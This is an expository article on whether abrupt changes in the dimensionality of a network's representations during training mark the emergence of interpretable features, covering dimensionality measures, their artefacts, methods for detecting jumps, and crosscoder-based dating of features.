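# Whether jumps in dimensionality during training predict the emergence of interpretable features

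## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next, over thousands or millions of small steps. As the weights change, so does the dimensionality of the network's activity, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which that activity varies. Dimensionality can rise or fall abruptly partway through training. Some researchers interpret these jumps as the moments when the network forms features, which are internal signals for properties a person can name, such as a closed loop in a handwritten digit. Whether they are right is an open question in developmental interpretability. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes this field as the study of how the mechanisms inside a network form, evolve and stabilise during training,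 whereas most interpretability research analyses a finished network.

### Representations and their dimensionality

A network passes each input through a series of layers. A layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number per input, its activation. If a layer has 128 units and the network processes 10,000 images, the layer's activations form a table of 10,000 rows and 128 columns. This table is the layer's representation of those images. Each row gives the coordinates of a point in a space with 128 axes, so one can picture the representation as a cloud of 10,000 points.

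The number of axes is only an upper limit on the dimensionality. In a plain-language introduction to research on the dimension of data, Ansuini counts each pixel in an image as one dimension, or three in colour, so a high-resolution image typically has more than a million. But neither pixels nor units vary independently. Two units that always rise and fall together contribute only one direction. Similarly, crumbs scattered over a tabletop have three coordinates each but form a two-dimensional cloud.

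Real clouds are seldom perfectly flat. They stretch far in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a researcher has to decide how much a thin direction counts. Different measures weight thin directions differently, so a figure for dimensionality means little without the name of the measure. A jump is a rise or fall in such a figure that is large and fast compared with the ordinary variation of the same curve.

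Papers don't all use the same terms in the same way. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) also studies abrupt changes in "effective dimensionality", but computes it from gradients, the directions in which training is about to move the weights. The gradients may change suddenly without a sudden change in the activations, so results about gradients need a separate check before they are applied to activations.

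### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a direction or a unit in a representation that responds to a property a person can name. In a network that reads digits, one direction might separate images with a closed loop (0, 6, 8, 9) from images without one. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, under which a feature's activation must predict the concept, and raising or suppressing that activation must change what the network does. The two standards differ because, as Kendiukhov points out, information can be present in the activations without the network using it. The same direction could therefore meet the looser standard early in training and the stricter one much later, or never.

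Features often do not correspond to single units. Many units respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions ($m$ features in $d$ dimensions, with $m$ much larger than $d$). The features cannot then all be perpendicular, so they partly overlap.

A plane, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three arrows of length one, each 120 degrees from the others. Suppose that each arrow represents a feature and only one feature is active at a time. Projecting the activity onto the three arrows then gives 1 for the active feature and −½ for each of the others, so a threshold can identify the active one. Three features therefore fit into two dimensions, though they interfere with one another. Adding the third feature need not raise the dimensionality, so a feature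 could emerge during training without a jump in dimensionality.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Units with mixed responses do not prove it, because they can arise even in networks with enough units to give each feature its own.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. One head records at each position which token (a word or piece of a word) came just before. The other, called an induction head, uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. After the sequence A B C A B, the circuit makes the model more likely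 to predict C. A feature can form before the circuit that uses it, so the emergence of features and circuits needs to be dated separately.

### Checkpoints, grokking and two kinds of transition

To study how a network changes during training, researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at particular training steps. Course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describe the standard procedure. Researchers save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, for example, or at logarithmically spaced steps. They then run the same analyses on every checkpoint, plot the results and look for sudden changes.

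Much of the evidence about sudden changes comes from grokking, a rise in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. The usual task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network soon answers every training example correctly but does little better than chance on unseen examples for many steps, until its accuracy on them climbs steeply.

Judged by accuracy alone, the network seems to learn the method all at once. Barez and colleagues describe in their survey how Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm inside such a network and traced it back through training. The circuit that generalises had grown gradually during the long plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy rose sharply only when that circuit was complete and the memorising parts gave way. Barez and colleagues conclude that internal and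 behavioural transitions need not happen at the same time or be equally abrupt. Attention heads can show the same mismatch in controlled settings, where many heads each change smoothly but their combined effect on performance is sharp.

A study of jumps and features therefore involves three curves, one each for dimensionality, the feature and performance. A jump in dimensionality may coincide with a leap in accuracy and still occur far from the training step at which any feature formed.

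### Marín's experiment

Javier Marín has given the hypothesis a concrete form. On 15 November 2025 he published *I Measured Neural Network Training Every 5 Steps for 10,000 Iterations* in the online publication Towards Data Science. He linked frequent measurement to features in the subtitle, "What High-Resolution Training Dynamics Taught Me About Feature Formation". He also wrote ndtracker, a free software package that records the dimensionality of a network's representations during training, offers four measures of it and flags jumps automatically. In *Neural Dimensionality Tracker (NDT)*, the package's page on the public Python software index PyPI, he equates jumps with "phase transitions".

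The term "phase transition" comes from physics, where it covers events such as freezing. A jump is visible in a curve, but calling it a phase transition also claims that the network has reorganised itself qualitatively, which needs separate evidence.

The package includes a script to reproduce the article's experiment. It trains a network to classify MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and 10 outputs (one per digit). Training uses Adam, a common rule for adjusting weights, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64 images. It runs for 8,000 steps (the article's title has 10,000 iterations), and the script measures dimensionality every five steps. Marín tells users to expect three distinct phases: collapse, expansion and stabilisation.

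Measuring every five steps yields 1,600 readings over the run. One pass through the training images takes about 938 steps, so nearly 190 of those readings fall within the first pass, which checkpoints every 1,000 steps would miss entirely. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017), which Marín cites as a foundation, gives a reason to look closely at this early period. It found that certain temporary defects in the training data can permanently impair a skill if they occur early in training. On its analysis, the first few passes through the data create strong connections that further training does not appear to change. But the study measured information in the weights and performance, not the dimensionality of representations or when features emerge.

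The reproduction script, as Marín describes it, has the same gap. He specifies the phases that the dimensionality curve should show but no test for features. A user who runs the script and sees a collapse followed by an expansion has confirmed only a pattern in one curve, and would have to check separately whether loops, strokes or any other features became detectable at the turning points.

### What a cheap signal would be worth

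Looking for features takes more work than measuring dimensionality, which requires only a batch of inputs, the activations they produce and some routine linear algebra. Nobody has to label the inputs or decide in advance what the network might be learning, and ndtracker can record dimensionality with one line inside the training loop.

Detecting features takes more work. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from the activations, requires labelled examples and a guess about which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of directions, few of them active at once. A person or an automated procedure must then work out what each direction responds to. Barez and colleagues note that a probe or autoencoder trained at one checkpoint works less well at another, because the network may have moved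 the same information into different directions.

Training autoencoders takes enough compute that researchers sample checkpoints coarsely. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) studies the birth and persistence of features using autoencoders trained at seven points in the training of two language models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) introduced SAE-Track, a method for producing a continual series of autoencoders across checkpoints more efficiently. Yang (2026) observes in *Feature Lottery?* that pinpointing when structure forms usually requires label-dependent measures that researchers apply only after the fact.

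If jumps did mark the arrival of features, a team could watch the dimensionality curve during training, save extra checkpoints whenever it moved, and focus resource-intensive analysis there. Kendiukhov has the more ambitious goal of noticing precursors of unsafe behaviour during training and intervening. That would require a signal that works in advance, not just one that looks suggestive in hindsight.

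### Four claims

The statement that jumps predict features can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that jumps and feature onsets coincide, meaning that they fall close together more often than expected by chance. An onset is the training step at which a feature first passes a stated test of presence. A set of runs in which onsets were no more common near jumps than near comparable steps chosen at random would refute this claim. The steps must be comparable because a great deal changes at the start of training, so two unrelated events that both tend to happen early will often occur close together. The number of jumps and features also matters, because if a run has three jumps and a hundred features, most features can appear near a jump only if they appear in groups.

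Precedence adds the requirement that the jump comes first. A claim of precedence fails if features regularly pass their test before the jump or at the same step. Establishing the order requires frequent measurements of both dimensionality and features. If features are tested only at checkpoints every 1,000 steps, a feature absent at step 2,000 and present at step 3,000 could have appeared before or after a jump at step 2,400, however often dimensionality was measured. The later event must also be the emergence of features. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that effective dimensionality collapsed before grokking in every run analysed, most strongly in the deepest hidden layer. But grokking is a rise in test accuracy, and the features behind that rise may have formed well before the collapse.

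Forecasting value is harder to establish. Someone who watches dimensionality during a new run, without knowing how it ends, should predict coming onsets better than someone who relies on simpler signals such as the loss (the error that training reduces) or the number of steps so far. The claim fails if adding dimensionality to those signals does not improve predictions on runs that were not used to build the forecast. A change can precede onsets without helping to forecast them. If every run opens with a collapse in dimensionality, the collapse comes before everything the network learns afterwards but does not help predict when the network will learn any of it. Few researchers have attempted this test. Barez and colleagues found that nearly all demonstrations of internal changes leading to behavioural ones are retrospective, with the signal chosen after the outcome was known.

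The last claim is that the jump, or the change in geometry behind it, causes the features to form. Experimenters would refute it if they prevented or delayed the jump, kept the rest of training the same, and found that the features still formed on schedule. Observation alone cannot settle whether the claim is true, because newly formed features might instead reshape the representation, or something else, such as a change in the learning rate, might cause both. Even if the jump helps to produce a feature, it could still add nothing to a forecast based on the loss curve.

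## Measuring dimensionality and detecting a jump

To draw a dimensionality curve, a researcher chooses a set of inputs, a layer and a measure. The researcher then chooses a rule for deciding which bends in the curve are jumps. Any of these choices can produce a jump or hide one.

### From activations to a spectrum

A researcher first picks a fixed set of inputs, often called a probe set (unrelated to the classifiers called probes), and runs it through the network at every checkpoint. Otherwise, the dimensionality curve would mix changes in the network with changes in the data. In *TGO-I*, Kapil and Upla (2026) tracked a vision transformer through 100 epochs, or passes over its training images. After each epoch, they ran the same 1,000 held-out validation images through the network, and they never took measurements on training batches.

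The researcher must also decide what a row of the table represents. Kapil and Upla's network cuts each image into 196 patches and adds one summary token, so 1,000 images produced 197,000 rows of 384 numbers. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues) used 15,000 text sequences and kept only the last token of each. The first table captures variation within images as well as between them, while the second captures only variation between sequences. Patches from the same image also tend to resemble each other, so the 197,000 rows contain less information than 197,000 independent rows would.

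Li and colleagues found the same broad pattern in intermediate layers as in the last one, but the choice of layer mattered a great deal in *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026). In its 36-layer language models, an early measurement of the spectrum was related to later training efficiency in the deepest layer stored, but the relation was weak or changed sign in early and middle layers. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) tracks two curves, one for the second-to-last hidden layer and one for the lowest rank found in any layer at a given epoch. The second curve bends when a different layer becomes the one with the lowest rank, even if neither layer changed abruptly. Choosing the layer in advance also matters, because someone who inspects 36 layers and reports the one with the sharpest bend is more likely to report a bend that arose by chance.

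The next step is to centre the data by subtracting each column's mean from every entry in that column. If a unit's activation drifts upward by the same amount on every input, the cloud of points moves without changing shape, and centring removes the movement. Without centring, the cloud's offset from the origin would count as an extra direction, possibly the largest one.

If $X$ is the centred table with $N$ rows, its covariance matrix is

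$$C = \frac{1}{N-1}X^{\top}X.$$

The eigenvalues of $C$, written $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, form the spectrum. The largest is the variance along the direction in which the cloud is longest, the next is the variance along the longest direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. Some measures use the singular values $\sigma_i$ of $X$ instead, which changes the results noticeably. Since $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2/(N-1)$, the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues.

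### Measures computed from the spectrum

The simplest measure is stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance of the largest direction:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1}.$$

Stable rank depends heavily on a single eigenvalue. Kapil and Upla use that name for a different formula, $\sum_i \lambda_i^2/\lambda_1^2$, so their values cannot be compared with stable ranks computed in the usual way.

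The participation ratio uses the whole spectrum but gives large eigenvalues extra weight by squaring them:

$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly $D$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio.

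Effective rank is less dominated by the largest directions. It treats each direction's share of the variance, $p_i = \lambda_i/\sum_j \lambda_j$, as a probability and takes the exponential of the entropy:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) applies the same formula to the singular values, each taken as a share of their sum, rather than counting the nonzero ones, because rounding errors alone can change that count drastically. Li and colleagues also call their measure RankMe but compute it from eigenvalues, so it is effective rank in the sense defined here.

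The measures can differ by more than a factor of two on the same representation. Suppose a representation has five directions with variances 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The total is 8, so the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. The participation ratio is 64/20 = 3.2. The shares of the variance are 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8, which give an effective rank of 4.0. The singular values are in the proportions 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which give a RankMe of 4.76.

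Suppose the largest variance doubles to 8 while the others stay the same. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the case where the largest variance stays at 4 and one of the small directions is deleted.

| Measure | (4,1,1,1,1) | (8,1,1,1,1) | (4,1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 | 2.12 | 2.58 |
| Effective rank | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.17 |
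| RankMe (singular values) | 4.76 | 4.44 | 3.79 |

Doubling the largest variance removes no direction, yet it lowers the first three measures more than deleting a direction does. A fall in stable rank is therefore weak evidence that a network has lost a direction. RankMe falls more when a direction is deleted, because taking square roots reduces how much the largest variance dominates.

*Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) gives the general result that multiplying any square matrix of rank two or more by a suitable invertible matrix can bring its stable rank arbitrarily close to 1. This loses no information, because multiplying by the inverse undoes it. Rotating the data, by contrast, leaves the stable rank unchanged.

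A rise in effective rank can also mislead. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the measure counts every direction with high variance, including those that do not help tell the classes apart. The authors hypothesize that effective rank detects collapse reliably but is a poorer guide to the quality of a representation.

### The rate of decay

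αReQ measures how quickly the eigenvalues shrink, instead of counting directions. It assumes that they follow a power law, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, so plotting the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its position gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$, the second direction has half the variance of the first, and the tenth has a tenth of it. A larger $\alpha$ means that the variance is more concentrated, so $\alpha$ usually rises when the other measures fall. An advantage of $\alpha$, according to Li and colleagues, is that it does not depend on the number of units in the layer.

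*Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) found approximate power laws in the intermediate layers of three common types of image network. But fitting a line produces a slope even when the points don't lie on one. The fit gives $\alpha = 0.82$ for the spectrum (4,1,1,1,1) and 1.23 for (8,1,1,1,1), although neither is close to a power law. Garrido and colleagues argue that the power-law assumption fails when a representation has collapsed, which is one of the events a jump detector is supposed to find.

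The slope also depends on which eigenvalues the researcher includes. Liu and colleagues fitted it to the eigenvalues at positions 100 to 200 in 12-layer models, 200 to 400 in 36-layer models and 400 to 800 in 48-layer models. They reasoned that larger models learn more directions, so the unlearned tail of the spectrum starts further out. The tail could also move outward within a single run as the network learns more directions, so a fixed window may gradually start to include directions the network has already learned.

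### Intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

All the measures so far treat the cloud as flat. Points scattered at random around a circle vary equally in two directions, so their stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank are all about 2. But a single coordinate, the angle, locates any point on the circle, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

The two-nearest-neighbour method (TwoNN) estimates this number. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced it. For each point, one finds the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest, and computes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$. If the density of points is roughly constant out to the second neighbour, the proportion of points with a ratio below $\mu$ is

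$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d},$$

where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. The density itself cancels out. In two dimensions, half the points have a second neighbour more than 1.41 times as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, the corresponding figure is only 1.07, because in high dimensions neighbours tend to lie at similar distances. To obtain $d$, one sorts the ratios, plots $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$ and fits a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate.

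Facco and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 points from a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions and estimated its dimension as 2.01. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme points, the estimate was only 6.05, because a few huge ratios distorted the fitted line. Discarding the largest 10 per cent of ratios raised the estimate to 22.16, and they made this trimming part of the procedure.

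TwoNN is sensitive to noise because it uses only the smallest distances in the data. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to points on a plane. The estimate stayed near 2 with around 1,000 points, but it rose as they added more, because neighbours became close enough for the noise to matter. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsamples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant. Chun and colleagues also found that TwoNN greatly overestimated the dimension of noisy artificial data. In language models, if every text begins with the same token, the activations at that position are identical. This makes $r_1$ zero and leaves the ratio undefined, so the researcher has to remove duplicates first.

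### False signals

A dimensionality measure can change abruptly for reasons unrelated to features, such as a change in the number of inputs. Chun and colleagues showed that the participation ratio, computed in the usual way, is strongly biased when there are few inputs. Its denominator amounts to the average squared similarity between the activations of two inputs, over all pairs. The usual calculation includes each input paired with itself, which inflates the average and lowers the ratio.

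For a representation that varies equally in $d$ directions, the uncorrected ratio from $N$ inputs is roughly $dN/(d+N)$. With 50 directions, 50 inputs give about 25, 100 give 33 and 1,000 give 48. Switching from 100 inputs to 1,000 partway through a series of checkpoints would therefore produce a jump even if the network had not changed. Keeping the number of inputs fixed avoids this, but a small set still understates real increases. With 50 inputs, a doubling of the true dimensionality from 50 to 100 would raise the ratio only from 25 to 33.

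The correction for sampling inputs averages only over combinations of different inputs. Chun and colleagues have a similar correction for unobserved units, which matters in brain recordings because they capture only a fraction of the neurons. It makes little difference in artificial networks, where every unit is available. They tested both corrections on the language model Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only 48 sentences per language, the uncorrected ratio was far too low, though the broad pattern across layers survived. Correcting for the sampling of inputs alone worked as well as applying both corrections. A small bias remains after correction because a ratio of two unbiased estimates is not exactly unbiased.

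Extremely large activations cause a different problem. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, they appeared in only two columns, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values hardly depended on the text, so centring would remove them if they appeared in every row. Because they appear only at some tokens, they remain as variance in a table with a row for every token.

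In a layer of 4,096 uncorrelated units, each with variance 1, the stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank are all 4,096. If one unit instead takes the value 1,000 at one row in a hundred and 0 elsewhere, its variance becomes 9,900, more than twice the total variance of the others. The stable rank then falls to 1.4, the participation ratio to 2.0 and the effective rank to 21, although the other 4,095 units have not changed.

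Massive activations also develop during training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked them across public checkpoints of the Pythia language models and found none at the start. In most middle layers, the largest activation kept growing relative to the median until training ended, while in shallow and deep layers it typically peaked early and then declined. In the 12-billion-parameter model, it reached about 3,200 times the median. The study did not measure dimensionality, but these patterns could produce a long fall in stable rank in a middle layer and a fall followed by a recovery in a shallow one. A researcher can check for this by recomputing the curve without the affected columns or tokens, or by using the weighted version of Chun and colleagues' estimator, which can give outlying inputs less influence.

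The training schedule can also produce jumps. Most large runs begin with a warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its maximum. Li and colleagues observed a rapid collapse of dimensionality in language models during this climb, which may have been caused by the growing size of the weight updates. Repeating the run with a longer warm-up would help to test this. If the collapse shifts with the schedule, then the schedule determines its timing, and any feature that emerges at the same time needs an independent test. Liu and colleagues also found that models trained with different batch sizes had different activation spectra even at the same loss, so changing the batch size during a run might be enough to change the measured dimensionality.

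### Activations, weights and gradients

Researchers also compute ranks and spectra for weights. As with gradients, a jump in the dimensionality of the weights need not appear in the activations, which depend on both the weights and the inputs. For example, if the inputs vary in only two directions, a linear layer produces a representation with at most two dimensions, even if its weight matrix has full rank.

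*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a clear example of jumps in the dimensionality of weights. It studies a three-layer linear network, which lacks the nonlinear step that ordinary networks apply after each layer, so its layers multiply together into a single matrix. The researchers trained the network to convergence, then lowered the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small, in steps of 0.01. The test error dropped sharply at two strengths, 0.42 and 0.36, and each time the effective rank of the combined matrix rose by one. They interpret each rise as the network learning one more feature. Because the experiment varied regularisation strength rather than training time, it shows that a network's solution can gain directions one at a time, but not how abruptly they would appear during an ordinary training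 run.

Liu and colleagues computed a gradient for each held-out text, stacked the gradients as rows of a matrix and took its singular values. They write that activation spectra show "where representation variance lives", and gradient spectra "how concentrated the update is". A burst of learning in a few directions might concentrate the gradients well before the activations change much. The burst might also change the weights in ways that the probe set does not reveal.

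### Locating a break

Once the curve exists, the next task is to date its jumps. A common statistic compares the slope just after a step with the slope just before it. If $f(t)$ is the measured value at step $t$ and $\Delta$ is a chosen distance, the break statistic is

$$b(t) = f(t+\Delta) - 2f(t) + f(t-\Delta).$$

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) uses it on the language model BERT and takes the step with the highest value as the break.

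Suppose six readings are 10, 10, 10, 14, 18 and 18, and $\Delta$ is one reading. The statistic has no value at the first and last readings, which each lack a neighbour. It is 10 − 20 + 10 = 0 at the second reading, 14 − 20 + 10 = 4 at the third, 18 − 28 + 10 = 0 at the fourth, and 18 − 36 + 14 = −4 at the fifth. The maximum is at the third reading, the last flat one before the climb. The statistic is zero in the middle of the climb because the slope is equally steep on both sides. The maximum therefore marks the start of a rise, which matters when judging whether a feature appeared before or after it.

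When dimensionality falls, the signs reverse. The readings 18, 18, 14, 10, 10 give −4 where the fall begins and +4 where it ends.Since the maximum marks the start of a rise but the end of a fall, a researcher needs the minimum to date the start of a fall.

The calculation also requires evenly spaced measurements. *Representations Have Trajectories* computes ranks at epochs such as 1, 10, 50, 100 and 200. If a curve rose by one unit per epoch, the readings at epochs 10, 50 and 100 would give 100 − 2 × 50 + 10 = 10, falsely indicating a break in a straight line. Dividing each difference by the number of epochs it covers corrects this. Chen and colleagues estimate values for missing checkpoints from the available ones. This can hide a break, since a value placed on a straight line between its two neighbours always gives a statistic of zero.

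A more serious weakness is that the rule returns a break even when the curve has no jump, because the statistic always has a maximum. The readings 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9 merely fluctuate around 10, but the statistic reaches its maximum of 0.3 at the third reading, so the rule again returns that reading as the break. Noise also affects the statistic more than the curve. If the readings have independent errors with standard deviation $s$, the statistic has a standard deviation of about $2.4s$. In a run with 1,600 readings, like the one in Marín's script, noise alone would typically produce a maximum of around $8s$. A maximum below that is no evidence of a jump. The location of the maximum therefore means little until the researcher has compared its height with the maxima from curves that contain no jump, such as simulated curves with the same noise.

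### The sampling interval

Whether a change looks abrupt depends on how often someone measures it. Suppose dimensionality rises steadily over 40 training steps. Measuring every 5 steps gives about seven readings during the rise, so the plot shows a gradual increase. Measuring every 1,000 steps will usually give none, so the plot shows one value at one checkpoint and a different value at the next. A rise that took 900 steps could look the same at that interval.

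*Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) measured effective rank at 11 checkpoints spread evenly over 10,000 steps. In several layers it fell sharply between steps 8,000 and 9,000, which the paper interprets as a sign of a reorganisation resembling a phase transition. But those steps are consecutive checkpoints, so the fall may have taken ten steps or the full thousand. Finding out would require more checkpoints in that interval.

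The Pythia models each have 154 public checkpoints, at step 0, at powers of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step processes about two million tokens, so beyond step 1,000 the checkpoints are roughly two billion tokens apart. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic scale, which can make a gradual change late in training look sudden. A change between steps 1,000 and 11,000 covers more than a factor of ten on that scale, while a change of the same length between steps 100,000 and 110,000 covers only a factor of 1.1. Chen and colleagues checked for this kind of artefact by replotting their curves against other quantities, including the overall size of the weights, and the breaks remained.

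It helps to report both the spacing of the measurements and how long a jump lasted, for instance as the number of training steps between 10 and 90 per cent of the total change. If the measured duration is no longer than the spacing, it is only an upper limit on the true duration.

### Separating jumps from noise

The simplest detector is an outlier threshold, which flags any change between readings larger than some multiple of the usual variation. PyPI gives no threshold for the detector in Marín's package. If the noise is normally distributed, a threshold of two standard deviations would flag about 4.6 per cent of changes, or some 70 false alarms in 1,600 readings. A stricter threshold removes most of these but may miss a real change that spreads over several readings, none of them unusual by itself.

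A temporary spike can also cross a threshold, for example when a brief instability in training raises dimensionality for a single checkpoint. A change-point test handles this better because it compares the levels before and after a given moment. In its basic form, it fits one average to the whole curve, then tries every possible split and fits separate averages to the two parts.

Fitting a single average to the readings 10, 10, 10, 14, 18 and 18 leaves a total squared error of 77.3. Splitting the series after the third reading reduces the error to 10.7, and splitting it after the fourth reduces it to 12. The two splits fit almost equally well because the rise took more than one reading, so the date of the jump is uncertain by about the length of the rise. The best split removes 86 per cent of the error here, compared with only 30 per cent in the series that fluctuates around 10.

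Some split will always reduce the error a little, so the test needs a benchmark. One option is to shuffle the readings many times and see how often a shuffled series does as well as the real one. But neighbouring points on a training curve usually resemble each other, and shuffling destroys that resemblance, so a curve that drifts slowly upward will easily pass the test even though it has no jump. A fairer method is to fit a smooth trend first and then check whether adding a jump improves the fit.

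Hidden Markov models can analyse many curves at once. In these models, the network is in one of a few unobserved states at each checkpoint. Each state has typical values for the measured quantities and a probability of moving to each other state. Fitting the model yields the states and the most likely path through them. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* explains that, unlike ordinary clustering, this method takes the order of the checkpoints into account. In its example, a hidden Markov model fitted only to statistics of the weights divided a grokking run into three phases that roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and convergence.

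Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed the approach in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*. They computed 14 statistics of the weights, including their average size and spread, for 40 runs of each task. They chose the number of states with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises additional states. Networks learning modular addition took different paths from run to run, and some generalised thousands of epochs before others. All 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order when the task was classifying the images in CIFAR-100.

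The model divided the image runs into states even though Hu and colleagues describe that training as smooth. A boundary between states means that one set of typical values has begun to fit better than another, which also happens on a gradual slope, so a boundary alone does not show a jump. A researcher could use dimensionality measures in such a model instead of weight statistics, but would still have to check how fast the curve moved at each boundary.

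### Repeating the run

A random seed determines a network's initial weights and usually the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can develop differently, so a jump in one run might be an accident of that run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia model. Most runs developed very consistently. Only two of the 50 had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were at the largest size, and they were the only runs in which the loss spiked during training. Someone who had trained only one of those two could not have known that its behaviour was unusual.

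With only three seeds, a two-standard-deviation rule can never flag a run, because none of the three values can lie more than 1.2 standard deviations from their average.

It is safer to detect jumps in each run before combining the results. If ten runs each jump abruptly but at different steps, their average rises gradually and may show no jump. A jump that occurs at the same step under every seed may come from something all the runs share, such as the learning-rate schedule. If the step varies, a researcher can check whether a feature appears earlier in runs that jump earlier. That comparison is possible with forty runs of modular addition that generalise thousands of epochs apart, but not with a single run, even one measured every five steps.

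## Finding out when an interpretable feature appears

To compare the timing of a jump in dimensionality with that of a feature, a researcher needs to know when the feature appeared, which depends on the test used to detect it. The researcher also has to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints, which is hard for features extracted with a sparse dictionary. The numbering of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 512 in an autoencoder trained on the checkpoint from step 1,000 may be unrelated to feature 512 in one trained on the checkpoint from step 2,000.

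### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single dictionary for many checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the Pythia models in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*.

The researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint and records the activations of one layer. Each token $x$ then has one vector of activations, $a^{\theta}(x)$, per checkpoint $\theta$. The crosscoder has an encoder for each checkpoint, which turns the vector into a list of scores, one per feature. It adds up the scores from all checkpoints and sets the low ones to zero:

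$$f(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_{\theta} W_{\text{enc}}^{\theta}\, a^{\theta}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right).$$

The result, $f(x)$, is a sparse code that all the checkpoints share. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which tries to rebuild that checkpoint's activations from the code:

$$\hat a^{\theta}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\theta} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\theta}.$$

Here $d_i^{\theta}$ is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $\theta$, and its length is the decoder norm. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows with $f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i^{\theta}\rVert$, the size of each feature's contribution.

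Suppose a feature responds to plural nouns and has a code of 2 on the word "keys". If the network has no direction for plurals at step 500, any contribution from the feature would worsen the reconstruction and add to the penalty, so training shrinks the decoder norm for that step towards zero. If the network has one at step 5,000, the decoder norm for that step might be 1, and the feature would contribute a vector of length 2. A plot of the decoder norm across checkpoints therefore shows when the feature appears and how its strength changes.

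Ge and colleagues used a version in which absent features keep a small positive norm, so they needed a cut-off and counted a feature as present wherever its norm exceeded 0.3. But *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the shape of a decoder-norm curve is meaningful, because doubling a feature's codes and halving all its decoder norms leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A fixed cut-off therefore treats features unequally unless the researcher first rescales each curve, for example by dividing it by its maximum.

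Ge and colleagues compared the decoder norm with the errors of probes trained at each checkpoint to predict from the activations whether a given crosscoder feature was active. The errors were smaller where the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87 between the two, so the norm tracks how easily a simple classifier can detect the feature. Because the crosscoder supplied the labels, this agreement does not show that the feature corresponds to anything a person could name.

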